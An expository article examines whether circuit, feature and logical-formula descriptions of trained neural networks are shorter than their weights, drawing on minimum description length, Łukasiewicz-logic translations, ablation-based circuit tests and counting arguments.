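# Whether circuit and logical descriptions of trained neural networks are shorter than their weights

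## Weights, circuits and the length of a description

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Developers set up a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The trained weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of which operations run in which order) together determine everything the network computes. A language model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

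Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a trained neural network as parts that each do a job, as an algorithm, or as a logical or mathematical formula. They do this partly because they hope the new description will be shorter and simpler than the weights, but it is not obvious when that hope is justified.

There is good reason to expect trained networks to have descriptions shorter than their weights. A network that answers correctly on inputs that were not in its training data must have learned some regularity, and regularity makes short descriptions possible. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents a theory of learning based on this link. But the weights are already a complete, executable description, and training rewards good outputs, not a short account of how the network produces them. Some weights may encode facts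 that share no pattern, and others may retain traces of their random starting values. A comparison of lengths also means little unless it specifies the description's language, the inputs it covers and how much error it may contain.

### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A neuron is the smallest working unit of a network. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a separate weight, adds the products and a learned number called the bias (also counted here as a weight), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that all take the same inputs. If a layer has 100 inputs and 100 neurons, its weights, excluding biases, form a matrix, a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. Most of the weights in a large network are in bigger matrices of this kind.

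The numbers that come out of the neurons are activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over.

Present-day language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Arora, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text. Every layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each of these adds its output to that list. The attention block consists of attention heads. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token and brings over information in that proportion. The MLP is made of neurons and processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit.

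### What mechanistic interpretability tries to produce

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. It defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as better control. This definition doesn't mention length, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the field as a set of techniques for explaining networks succinctly. The difference matters because an explanation could allow good predictions and still be longer than the weights.

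The length of a description depends on the parts chosen. Neurons and attention heads would take the least space to specify, since the architecture already lists them. But many of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally along architectural lines. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation spread over many neurons that match a single concept. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of such patterns and rebuilds each activation from a few entries. The original network does not contain this dictionary, so the description must include it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that the dictionary is also not unique, because the same activations allow several different sets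 of features.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a small part of the network responsible for a behavior and explaining its components in human-readable terms as separate phases. A short list of components can therefore come with a long explanation, or with none. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and so no standard way to measure one.

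### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits that it takes to write something down in a stated language. The description language is the agreed code: a programming language, a class of formulae, a list of components and connections, or English. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the usual formal condition. A rule that assigns a length ℓ(f) to every object f counts as a description language if

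Σ 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1,

with the sum running over all the objects. This is the Kraft condition, and it guarantees a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. It also makes short descriptions scarce. Every object with a description of at most k bits contributes at least 2^(−k) to the sum, so there can be no more than 2^k of them. Plain storage fits the scheme as well: a network with b bits for each of its N weights has a description of about bN bits.

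The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that outputs it and then halts. Grünwald illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four zeros for every one but is otherwise random, so it can be compressed by a fixed fraction, here to roughly 7,200 bits, but no further. Noise in a weight matrix behaves much like the third string when the values cluster around zero.

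By the invariance theorem, the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This constant is negligible compared with terabytes of weights, but it may exceed the length of a one-page explanation. No program can find the shortest description of every object, so anyone measuring length in practice has to use a narrower language and will miss the regularities it cannot express.

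Narrow languages can differ a great deal in how long their descriptions are. A Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, can compute a value once and use it in many places. A formula is a logical expression written as a tree, so it must write out a repeated part in full each time. Theorems about translating neural networks into logic depend heavily on whether the translation can be a circuit or must be a formula.

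### The network as data

The minimum description length principle, MDL for short, is a rule for choosing between hypotheses. In its simplest form, the two-part code, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. Grünwald's example is a curve through scattered points. A straight line costs few bits but leaves large errors to write down. A polynomial of very high degree leaves no errors but has a long list of coefficients. The minimum lies somewhere between, and the second term pays only for the errors, not for the whole of the data. The coefficients need a precision as well, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that for neural networks the choice of precision itself shifts the balance between the two terms.

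In ordinary machine learning, the network is the hypothesis and the data come from the world. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles for interpretability, treating what the network computes as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The first term of the description length then measures how complex the explanation is. The second measures how faithful it is, as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. These corrections are the residual, the information that must be added to a description to recover the original exactly. The original can be the weights themselves or only the behaviour. These are different targets, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight file but not the function.

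Because the network is fully known, without measurement noise, Gauderis and colleagues can fix how much error is tolerable and then look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the sum. This is the approach of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression under a permitted loss. They also separate the complexity of the components from that of the wiring between them. Cutting a network into more pieces makes each piece simpler but the wiring diagram longer, so it shortens the overall description only if the pieces save more than the diagram adds.

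An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations. A short program that sorts numbers may be behaviourally faithful to a network that sorts them with a quite different algorithm.

### A matrix with a pattern in it

Suppose a layer has a 100 by 100 matrix of weights, stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 160,000 bits. Suppose also that this matrix is a rank-one matrix plus noise. Each entry of a rank-one matrix is the product of two numbers, u_i for its row and v_j for its column, so two vectors of 100 numbers determine all 10,000 entries. At 16 bits per number, the vectors take 3,200 bits, a fiftieth of the original.

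Recovering the original weights also requires storing the noise. If the noise spans a sixty-fourth of the range of the weights, each entry of the residual needs 10 bits instead of 16, or 100,000 bits for the whole matrix. The pattern and residual together take 103,200 bits, 35.5% fewer than the original weights. The same matrix therefore shrinks 50-fold if the noise can be discarded, but only by about a third if it has to be kept.

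The gap widens as matrices grow. The vectors grow with the side of the matrix and the noise grows with its area:

| Side of the matrix | Stored weights (bits) | Pattern only (bits) | Pattern and residual (bits) | Saving, pattern only | Saving, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 | 50-fold | 35.5% |
| 1,000 | 16,000,000 | 32,000 | 10,032,000 | 500-fold | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,600,000,000 | 320,000 | 1,000,320,000 | 5,000-fold | 37.5% |

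A description that recovers the matrix exactly saves at most 37.5% of the bits, however large the matrix, because 10 of every 16 bits are noise. Finding a simpler pattern would not help, because describing the current one already takes almost no bits.

An intermediate option is to keep the residual to 4 bits an entry, which describes the smallest matrix in 43,200 bits but leaves a small error in every weight. Inspecting the matrix alone can't show whether that error is harmless. Ten thousand small deviations may cancel out in later layers or add up, and some of what looks like noise may be a second, fainter pattern that matters for rare inputs. Finding out requires running the network without the discarded detail. A claim that a network is "really" just its pattern is therefore partly a claim about its behaviour on some set of inputs, and it needs behavioural evidence.

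### Which length against which

Discussions of whether explanations are short often run together three comparisons that can come out differently for the same network.

**A global description against the stored weights.** A global description covers every input in a stated distribution, and its length includes any dictionary or list of components it relies on. The matrix example is a global description. If the matrix held many rank-one patterns instead of one, each would take 3,200 bits to describe, so a list of 50 would be as long as the stored matrix and a list of 200 would be four times as long. This could happen in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one parts and permits more parts than the matrix has rows and columns.

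A per-input description says what the network does on one input, and it can be compared with the weights used on that input. Networks seem not to use all their weights on every input. For example, a rank-one part contributes nothing when the input vector is at right angles to v. If only two of the 200 patterns are active on a given input, writing them out takes 6,400 bits, but a reader who already has the list needs only 16 bits to identify them. The global description still takes 640,000 bits. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be quoted as the length of the explanation.

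Short per-input descriptions do not always add up to a global one. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme case in which each data point has its own small, made-up component, which produces the network's output on that point and is declared the only active component there. Each per-input description is then as short as possible and every output is right, but together the components are a lookup table of the training data. The table can be built without examining the network's internals, and it fails on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues rule it out by requiring that the inactive components can be removed in any combination without harm. They say it is an open question how far their own decomposition meets this requirement.

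Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish three things that a per-input description can describe. Sparse autoencoders aim for short descriptions of the activations. Their own method aims for short descriptions of the weights that matter on an input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation that turns the input into the output, including its nonlinear steps, and they regard the description length of the weights in use as only a proxy for that.

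An explanation several times longer than a network's weights can still be much shorter than its execution trace, the full record of the intermediate values computed when the network runs on given inputs. The trace grows with the number of inputs. The 100 outputs of the example layer take 1,600 bits for one input, so they fill as much space as the matrix after 100 inputs and 10,000 times as much after a million.

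The weights are also a compression of the trace. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) defines conditional Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another. The trace has low complexity given the weights and the inputs, because a short program can produce all of it by running the network. If only bits are counted, the weights are therefore hard to improve on as a compression of the trace. The comparison is useful in languages that measure more than storage, for example by counting the steps of a proof that a reader must check, or the coincidences that an explanation leaves unaccounted for.

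The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, proposes an accounting of the latter sort in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible settings. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one per setting. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to 107.25. Adding the regular placement of the NOT gates requires 15 more bits and lowers the total only to 107.17. Also noticing that every AND in the upper half faces an OR in the lower half shows that the lower half is the exact negation of the upper, so the output must be TRUE, and the total drops to 23 bits. These 23 bits completely explain why the output is always TRUE but leave most of the circuit unspecified. No one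 could rebuild the circuit from them, because they don't specify which gates the upper half contains.

Researchers disagree about which of the three comparisons an explanation needs to win.

### Circuit claims and how ablation tests them

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. It is described as a set of components and the connections between them. The term does not refer to logic gates here. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that its components produce the behaviour and that the network's other components contribute little to it.

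The standard test is ablation: the researcher removes or replaces part of the network and sees whether the behaviour changes. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, which sets a component's activation to its average over a dataset. They score the outcome on a scale where the intact model M gets 1 and a model with every candidate component ablated gets 0. With m for the average score on the task, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

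(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. Completeness uses the same fraction for the reverse experiment, in which only the circuit is ablated. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0: it suffices for the behaviour, and nothing else can stand in for it.

One of their tests concerns grammar. Given a sentence opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has", and the score is the difference between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, on average over four sentence patterns. In a model with half a million neurons, 19 bits are enough to name one, so a list of 200 takes under 4,000 bits. The list is this short because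 it only identifies the neurons. Running the circuit still requires their weights and those of the attention heads that feed them.

Ablation results depend on the reference value the researcher substitutes for the missing parts, a point *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) stresses. In its tests, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task, while a larger set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model. The higher score suggests that some of the ablated heads had been suppressing the behaviour, and is hardly a sign that the 189 heads copy the model perfectly. The paper reports whole populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

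Circuit size is usually a count. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the fraction of the network's connections that the circuit keeps, which is easy to compute but is not a length in bits. Size also depends on the kind of circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and extracted several circuits from the same models: a compact one that only preserves the prediction, a wider one that also keeps the surrounding read, write and routing components, and one pruned to a fixed loss of accuracy. When they compared two models by their most important attention heads, the overlap was high if they broke ties by a fixed rule but fell sharply if they broke them at random. They argue that preserving behaviour does not single out one circuit. A circuit's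 size can therefore be compared with the size of the weights only if the extraction rule, the reference value and the permitted loss are reported with it.

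## Translating networks into logical formulae

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised nerve cells in propositional logic, where statements are either true or false and combine through AND, OR and NOT. Each neuron is on or off, and it switches on when enough of its inputs are on. The threshold neuron generalises this idea. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input of weight −1 with a threshold of 0 gives NOT.

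McCulloch and Pitts proved that such networks correspond to temporal propositional expressions, which are propositional formulae that also refer to time, such as "C is on at step t exactly when A and B were both on at step t − 1". They used a larger set of expressions to cover recurrent networks, whose signals can loop back to neurons they have already passed. Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, review this result and several later ones for networks with 0/1 inputs, and remark that no one had thoroughly analysed the sizes of the translations.

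A proof that networks can be translated into logical formulae has little bearing on description length unless it also bounds the size of the formulae. Any network on a real computer trivially has a logical description, because its numbers have finitely many bits. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and a table can list the output for each one. For ten 16-bit inputs, that table has 2¹⁶⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁸.

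### Boolean rules for floating-point networks

Ahvonen and colleagues prove size bounds for networks that compute with floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. They translate these networks into Boolean network logic. A program in this logic is a list of Boolean variables, each with a rule that computes its next value from the variables' current values. In each round, all the rules run at once. For example, X starts as TRUE and the rules are X := NOT X and Y := Y AND X. If the input Y starts as TRUE, it stays TRUE for one round and is FALSE from then on. The size of a program is the number of variables, truth constants, NOTs and ANDs in its rules.

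Take a network with N neurons and L connections, whose activation functions consist of at most P polynomial pieces with powers no higher than Ω (set to at least 2). Ahvonen and colleagues construct an equivalent program of size

O((NPΩ + L)(r⁴ + r³β + r²β² + rβ³)),

where β is the base of the number format, r is the number of digits in the fraction or the exponent, whichever is larger, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". For a fixed number format and fixed activation functions, the bound shrinks to O(N + L). Each connection carries one weight and each neuron one bias, so N + L is simply the number of weights in the network.

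A 16-bit number has about 11 binary digits in its fraction. With r = 11 and β = 2, the second bracket comes to a constant of 17,875. Practical multiplication circuits are much smaller, but the theorem alone would allow a program thousands of times longer than the list of weights.

The translation of a single neuron goes as follows.

1. **Encoding.** Each digit of a number gets β Boolean variables, exactly one of which is TRUE. Two more variables hold the signs of the fraction and the exponent. The number −0.2001 × 3¹²⁰, written in base 3 with four digits in the fraction and three in the exponent, takes 2 + 3 × 7 = 23 variables.
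2. **Multiplication.** The program multiplies every incoming activation by its weight, all at the same time. It adds the exponents, multiplies the fractions digit by digit, sums the partial products in pairs and rounds the result to fit the format.
3. **Addition.** It adds the products and the bias in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on up a tree. Each addition first shifts one number so that the exponents agree.
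4. **Activation.** It compares the total with the boundaries between the pieces of the activation function and evaluates the right piece. For ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero, there are two pieces.
5. **Timing.** A row of extra variables acts as a counter, so that all neurons pass on their new values in the same round.

A network updates a neuron in one step, but the program needs many rounds to do the same. The number of rounds per network step is called the time delay, and it grows only with the logarithms of the quantities involved. For example, a neuron with 1,024 inputs needs about ten levels of addition, each taking a constant number of rounds. Ahvonen and colleagues accept this delay to keep the program small, because rules that did the whole calculation in one round would be far longer. Spreading the work over rounds also lets the program name an intermediate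 result and reuse it, which is possible in a Boolean circuit but not in a formula.

Translating a program into a network is much simpler. The rule X := Y AND Z becomes a ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and X := NOT Y becomes one with a weight of −2 and a bias of 1. After breaking long rules into rules with one operation each, Ahvonen and colleagues turn a program of size s into a network with O(s) neurons. The delay is proportional to how deeply the program's operations are nested. So any function with a short program also has a small network, though training may still produce a much larger one.

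### Formulae with truth values between 0 and 1

Boolean translations have to spell out arithmetic digit by digit. Łukasiewicz logic avoids this by letting a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Its operations are

- ¬x = 1 − x, the counterpart of NOT;
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), the counterpart of OR;
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), the counterpart of AND.

Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1, and its operations agree with the Boolean operations at 0 and 1. In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved that its formulae express exactly the continuous functions with values between 0 and 1 that are made of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. A ReLU network also computes a continuous, piecewise linear function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that every ReLU network with integer weights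 and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 has an equivalent Łukasiewicz formula, and that every formula has an equivalent network.

Their algorithm first replaces each ReLU neuron by neurons that clip their sum at 1 as well as at 0. Writing σ for this clipping, ReLU(z) equals σ(z) + σ(z − 1) as long as z stays between 0 and 2. The algorithm then turns each clipped neuron into a formula by repeated use of the rule

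σ(f) = (σ(f − x₁) ⊕ x₁) ⊙ σ(f − x₁ + 1),

where f is the neuron's weighted sum and x₁ is the input with the largest weight. Each use lowers that weight by 1. Finally, the algorithm substitutes the formulae of one layer for the inputs of the next.

For σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), the rule leaves two smaller neurons, σ(−x₂ + x₃ − 1) and σ(−x₂ + x₃). The first is always 0, and the second is x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂. The result is x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂), or "x₁ and x₃ and not x₂". Interpretability researchers hope for formulae like this one, which is short enough to read at a glance and matches the neuron exactly.

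Larger weights can make the formulae much longer. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) define the length of a formula as the number of times variables occur in it, which is 3 in the example above. Because the rule splits each neuron into two, the lengths follow Pascal's triangle. For whole numbers m and b with b smaller than m, the neuron σ(mx − b) becomes a formula of length C(m + 1, b + 1) − 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula for σ(4x − 2) has length 9 and the formula for σ(20x − 10) has length 352,715, although each neuron has only one weight and one bias.

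Trained weights are not integers, and there are two ways to handle this. For rational weights, the algorithm multiplies the neuron by the common denominator and adds a division operator to the logic. A neuron that multiplies its single input by 0.37 then becomes a sum of the neurons σ(37x − i), each divided by 100, for i from 0 to 36. The rule produces a formula in which x occurs 2³⁸ − 39 times, or about 275 billion. Someone who recognizes that the neuron computes 0.37x can write it with only 37 occurrences, by adding 37 copies of x/100.

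The other way is to use a logic with a separate multiplication operator for every real number between 0 and 1. The same neuron then has length 1, because the formula is x with the operator for 0.37 in front. The weight is now part of the operator's symbol, so a count in bits still has to include it.

Constants play a similar role in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026), which shows that ReLU networks with rational weights and real-valued activations have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic. This logic adds to Łukasiewicz logic a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. Since truth values must stay in that interval, the translation first shrinks the range from −k to k to fit into it, with a different scale for each k. Heiman and colleagues describe a natural connection between the truth constants and the network's weights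 and biases. Equal expressive power means that the networks and the logic can express the same functions, up to this scaling, but it does not make either description shorter.

### Depth, repetition and the length of a formula

The form of the network affects the length of its formula too. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate this with the hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. A network with three ReLU neurons computes it, and their algorithm returns

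(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

Applying g twice gives a function with two peaks. A deep network can compute it by running two copies of the first network in sequence. Its formula is the one above with each x replaced by a copy of the whole formula, so x occurs 16 times. A shallow network with a single layer of five ReLU neurons can also compute the function. Zhang and Bölcskei find its formula too long to print, but substituting the parts they give shows that x occurs 61 times. The shallow network therefore has the longer formula, even though it has fewer weights than the deep one (16 against 22).

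Redundant parts of a network also end up in the formula. In another of their examples, a two-layer network with two inputs has a formula of length 4. Adding a layer that doesn't change the output raises the length to 8.

Applying g repeatedly makes the formula much longer than the network. A deep network that applies g ten times has 118 weights, but the formula has 4¹⁰ occurrences of x, more than a million. A different formula could be shorter, but it would still contain x at least 1,024 times, because the function's steepest slope is 1,024. A single x has a slope of 1, ¬ only reverses the sign, and neither ⊕ nor ⊙ can produce a slope greater than the sum of its two parts' slopes. Each further application of g doubles the minimum number of occurrences but adds only 12 weights to the network.

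x occurs a million times because the formula has to be written as one tree. Naming intermediate results avoids this repetition. If y₁ stands for (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), y₂ for the same expression with y₁ in place of x, and so on, then ten lines with four operations each describe the whole function.

In *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, Preto and Finger encounter exponential growth at a different point. Their method, which they summarised in 2026, first lists every linear piece of the function with the region of inputs where it applies. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum on, so 30 neurons have over a billion combinations of states. Not every combination has to occur, but Preto and Finger warn that this step can make the description exponentially longer in the number of neurons. The second step translates the list into logic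 and takes only polynomial time. They plan a direct translation that follows the network's architecture and avoids the list, which they consider an important step towards larger real-world networks.

Their planned method should help shorten the formulae, but it would still not look for the simplest one. The 2026 paper by Zhang and Bölcskei is about how all the formulae and networks that compute the same function are related. Some ways of changing a network without changing its function were already known, such as multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, or replacing neurons with others in the same layer that add up to the same function. These operations cannot turn every network into every equivalent one. For example, the two-layer expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) equals the one-layer expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x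 − 1) for every x, but no change within a single layer turns one into the other.

Zhang and Bölcskei translate the network into a formula in Łukasiewicz logic, rewrite the formula with the axioms of the logic, and translate the result back into a network. They use Chen Chung Chang's theorem that the axioms are enough to derive every valid equation. A finite set of rewriting rules can therefore turn any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function. If a trained network has a much smaller equivalent, some chain of rewrites leads to it. That chain still has to be found, and finding the smallest description is a hard problem even for Boolean functions.

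### One function in several languages

The majority function on 21 inputs is 1 when at least 11 of the inputs are 1. A threshold neuron computes it with 21 equal weights and a threshold of 11. At 16 bits per number, the weights and threshold take 352 bits.

One standard way to write a Boolean function is as an OR of ANDs, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. For the majority of 21 inputs, each condition requires a particular set of 11 inputs to be 1. There are C(21, 11) = 352,716 such sets, and each needs its own condition. Suppose exactly 11 inputs are 1. Some condition on the list must then hold. If that condition did not require all 11 to be 1, it would still hold after one of those it omitted changed to 0, and the formula would be true with only ten inputs equal to 1.

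A Boolean circuit can count instead. A full adder, which can be built from nine AND, OR and NOT gates, adds three bits and returns their sum as a two-bit number. Sixteen full adders and two four-gate adders for pairs of bits reduce the 21 inputs to a five-bit total, and four more gates check whether the total is at least 11. The circuit has 156 gates in all, and its size grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For 1,001 inputs it would have about 9,000 gates, whereas the number of conditions in the OR of ANDs would have 300 digits.

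The Łukasiewicz translation produces a long formula here too. The clipped neuron σ(x₁ + … + x₂₁ − 10) also computes majority on inputs of 0 and 1, and the rule from the 2024 algorithm turns it into a formula with C(22, 11) − 1 = 705,431 variable occurrences.

| Description language | Description of majority on 21 inputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "At least k of n" | Two numbers up to 31 | 10 |
| Threshold neuron | 21 weights and a threshold | 352 |
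| Boolean circuit | 156 gates | 2,808 |
| Łukasiewicz formula, by the rule | 705,431 variable occurrences | 5,643,446 |
| OR of ANDs | 352,716 conditions | 7,407,036 |

The bit counts assume simple codes. A gate and its two inputs take 18 bits, each condition takes one bit per input, and in the Łukasiewicz formula a variable takes 6 bits and an operation takes 2. Better codes would change the figures but not their order of magnitude.

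All five rows describe the same function exactly, so the differences in length come from the languages and don't measure how complicated majority is. With "at least k of n" in the vocabulary, the logical description is 35 times shorter than the neuron's weights. A researcher who compared the weights only with the OR of ANDs would wrongly conclude that they are about 21,000 times shorter than any logical description. Defining "at least k of n" adds a little length, but a description of many such neurons needs to define it only once.

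The OR of ANDs is also unusually long for a formula because it allows only two levels. Formulae with more levels can reproduce the adders' computation. A circuit in which no path passes through more than d gates unfolds into a formula with at most 2^d variable occurrences. For majority, the adders can be arranged so that d grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the formula's length grows as a power of that number. Most of the extra length for majority therefore comes from the two-level limit, while for the repeated hat function it comes from the fact that formulae cannot reuse intermediate results.

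### From "equivalent" to "simpler"

The translation theorems guarantee that an equivalent formula or program exists and limit how much longer than the network it can be. O(N + L) is one such upper limit, and a program that reached it would not compress the network. A network's equivalence to a logical formula therefore does not show that the network is simpler than it looks.

The result need not be readable either. In the program for a floating-point neuron, most of the rules deal with carrying digits, shifting exponents and rounding. Someone who wants to know what the neuron responds to would learn more from its weights. Ahvonen and colleagues also prove that one can replace every activation function in a network with almost any other, even the identity function, with only polynomial growth in the number of neurons. The network built with the identity function is equivalent to the original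 but would be a very poor explanation of it, because it would be linear in exact arithmetic and all its nonlinear behaviour comes from rounding and from the largest number that the format can hold.

Preto and Finger want exact formulae for a different purpose, formal verification, which means proving that a network has a property for all its inputs. One such property is that no small change to an input flips a confident positive decision. In Łukasiewicz logic, proving this means showing that one formula follows from others, which existing solvers can try to do without anyone reading the formulae. The problem is coNP-complete, so the solvers may need exponential time in the worst case, and longer formulae add to that time.

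These translations provide little evidence on whether formulae from trained networks tend to be short. Zhang and Bölcskei intend their algorithm for trained networks, but the examples in their 2024 paper are hand-built networks with at most three inputs. Their small whole-number weights are the most favourable case for producing short formulae. Researchers who have extracted short programs from small trained networks relied on further simplification rather than direct translation.

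A neuron that computes the majority of 21 inputs illustrates that simplification. Training is unlikely to give it 21 equal weights, so suppose the weights all differ but lie within 4% of 1, and the threshold is 10.5. Any eleven weights then add up to at least 10.56 and any ten to at most 10.4, so the neuron still computes majority on all 2,097,152 possible inputs of 0s and 1s. A translation that works for every floating-point input has to reproduce the 21 different weights, including their noise. The formula "at least 11 of 21" is correct only because the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, and that restriction has to come from knowledge of what the neuron receives, since its weights do not contain it.

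## What counting arguments say about short descriptions

A weight file chosen at random from all those of a given size almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The proof is short and applies to every description language. But training doesn't choose weights at random, so it is less clear what the proof implies for trained networks.

### The counting bound

A weight file of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible strings. A description that saves more than c bits has at most n − c − 1 bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of descriptions this short is

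1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each description stands for at most one string. Fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2ⁿ strings of length n therefore have a description more than c bits shorter than the string itself, which is less than one in 2^c. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the equivalent result that at least half of all strings of a given length shrink by no more than one bit, and at least three quarters by no more than two. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that no string needs a description much longer than itself, because a description can consist of the string and a short instruction to print it.

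The 100 by 100 matrix from the first section takes 160,000 bits to store. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁸¹ of its possible settings have a description more than 1% shorter. The proof requires only that each description in a language stand for one object, so it applies to circuits, formulae, English and any future language.

A description that leaves out details fits many weight files, which loosens the bound. If each description covers up to M files, the saving available for a typical file grows by log₂ M bits. Ignoring the order of the neurons in a hidden layer of 100 saves only about 525 bits, which is log₂ of the 100! possible orders. Ignoring the last 10 bits of each weight saves 100,000 bits for a matrix of 10,000 weights, even if the matrix contains no pattern.

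### Seiller's succinct algorithms

In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) applies the counting argument to algorithms. In his framework, a program is a finite graph whose points are states and whose arrows are steps from one state to the next. Each arrow carries a primitive instruction of a particular machine, such as "move right" on a Turing machine. An algorithm is a graph of the same kind, but its arrows carry names of operations, such as "take the remainder of x divided by y". A program implements an algorithm if one can build it by choosing a program for every name, replacing each arrow with a copy of the program for its name, and joining the copies where the arrows met. Seiller calls this glueing.

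Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor has a version that uses remainders and a more detailed version that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the detailed version also implements the remainder version, so one program can implement several algorithms. A program that finds remainders by long division implements only the remainder version. Seiller also gives stricter definitions, in which the names must stand for operations that belong to a stated data structure or satisfy stated axioms.

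By these definitions a neural network could already count as an algorithm, with one matrix operation per step. Seiller considers such a description too explicit to be informative, so he adds a condition on length. Take a function f for which f(n)/n tends to 0 as n grows, such as the square root. A program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

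If f is the square root, a program of a trillion bits needs an algorithm of at most a million bits. A method that halved the length of every program would not qualify under any permitted f once the programs were large enough. But the restriction on f concerns only the limit, so it excludes nothing for a single network of fixed size.

Seiller's Proposition 2 states that the share of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to 0 as n grows. He calls this an immediate consequence of standard counting arguments and gives no separate proof. If sizes are in bits, there are fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) algorithms of at most f(n) bits, compared with 2ⁿ programs. For n = 10,000 and f(n) = √n, the share would be below one in 2⁹⁸⁹⁹.

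This calculation requires that at most one program implements each algorithm, and the definition of implementation does not ensure that. Suppose an algorithm has two states and a single arrow named "run". For any program P, we can choose P as the program for "run". Glueing then replaces the arrow with P, and the result is P. Every program therefore implements this tiny algorithm, and once f(n) exceeds its size, the share of programs with an f-succinct algorithm is 1, not 0. The stricter definitions don't help, because Seiller sets no limit on which operations a data structure may contain, so one of them can be the function that P computes.

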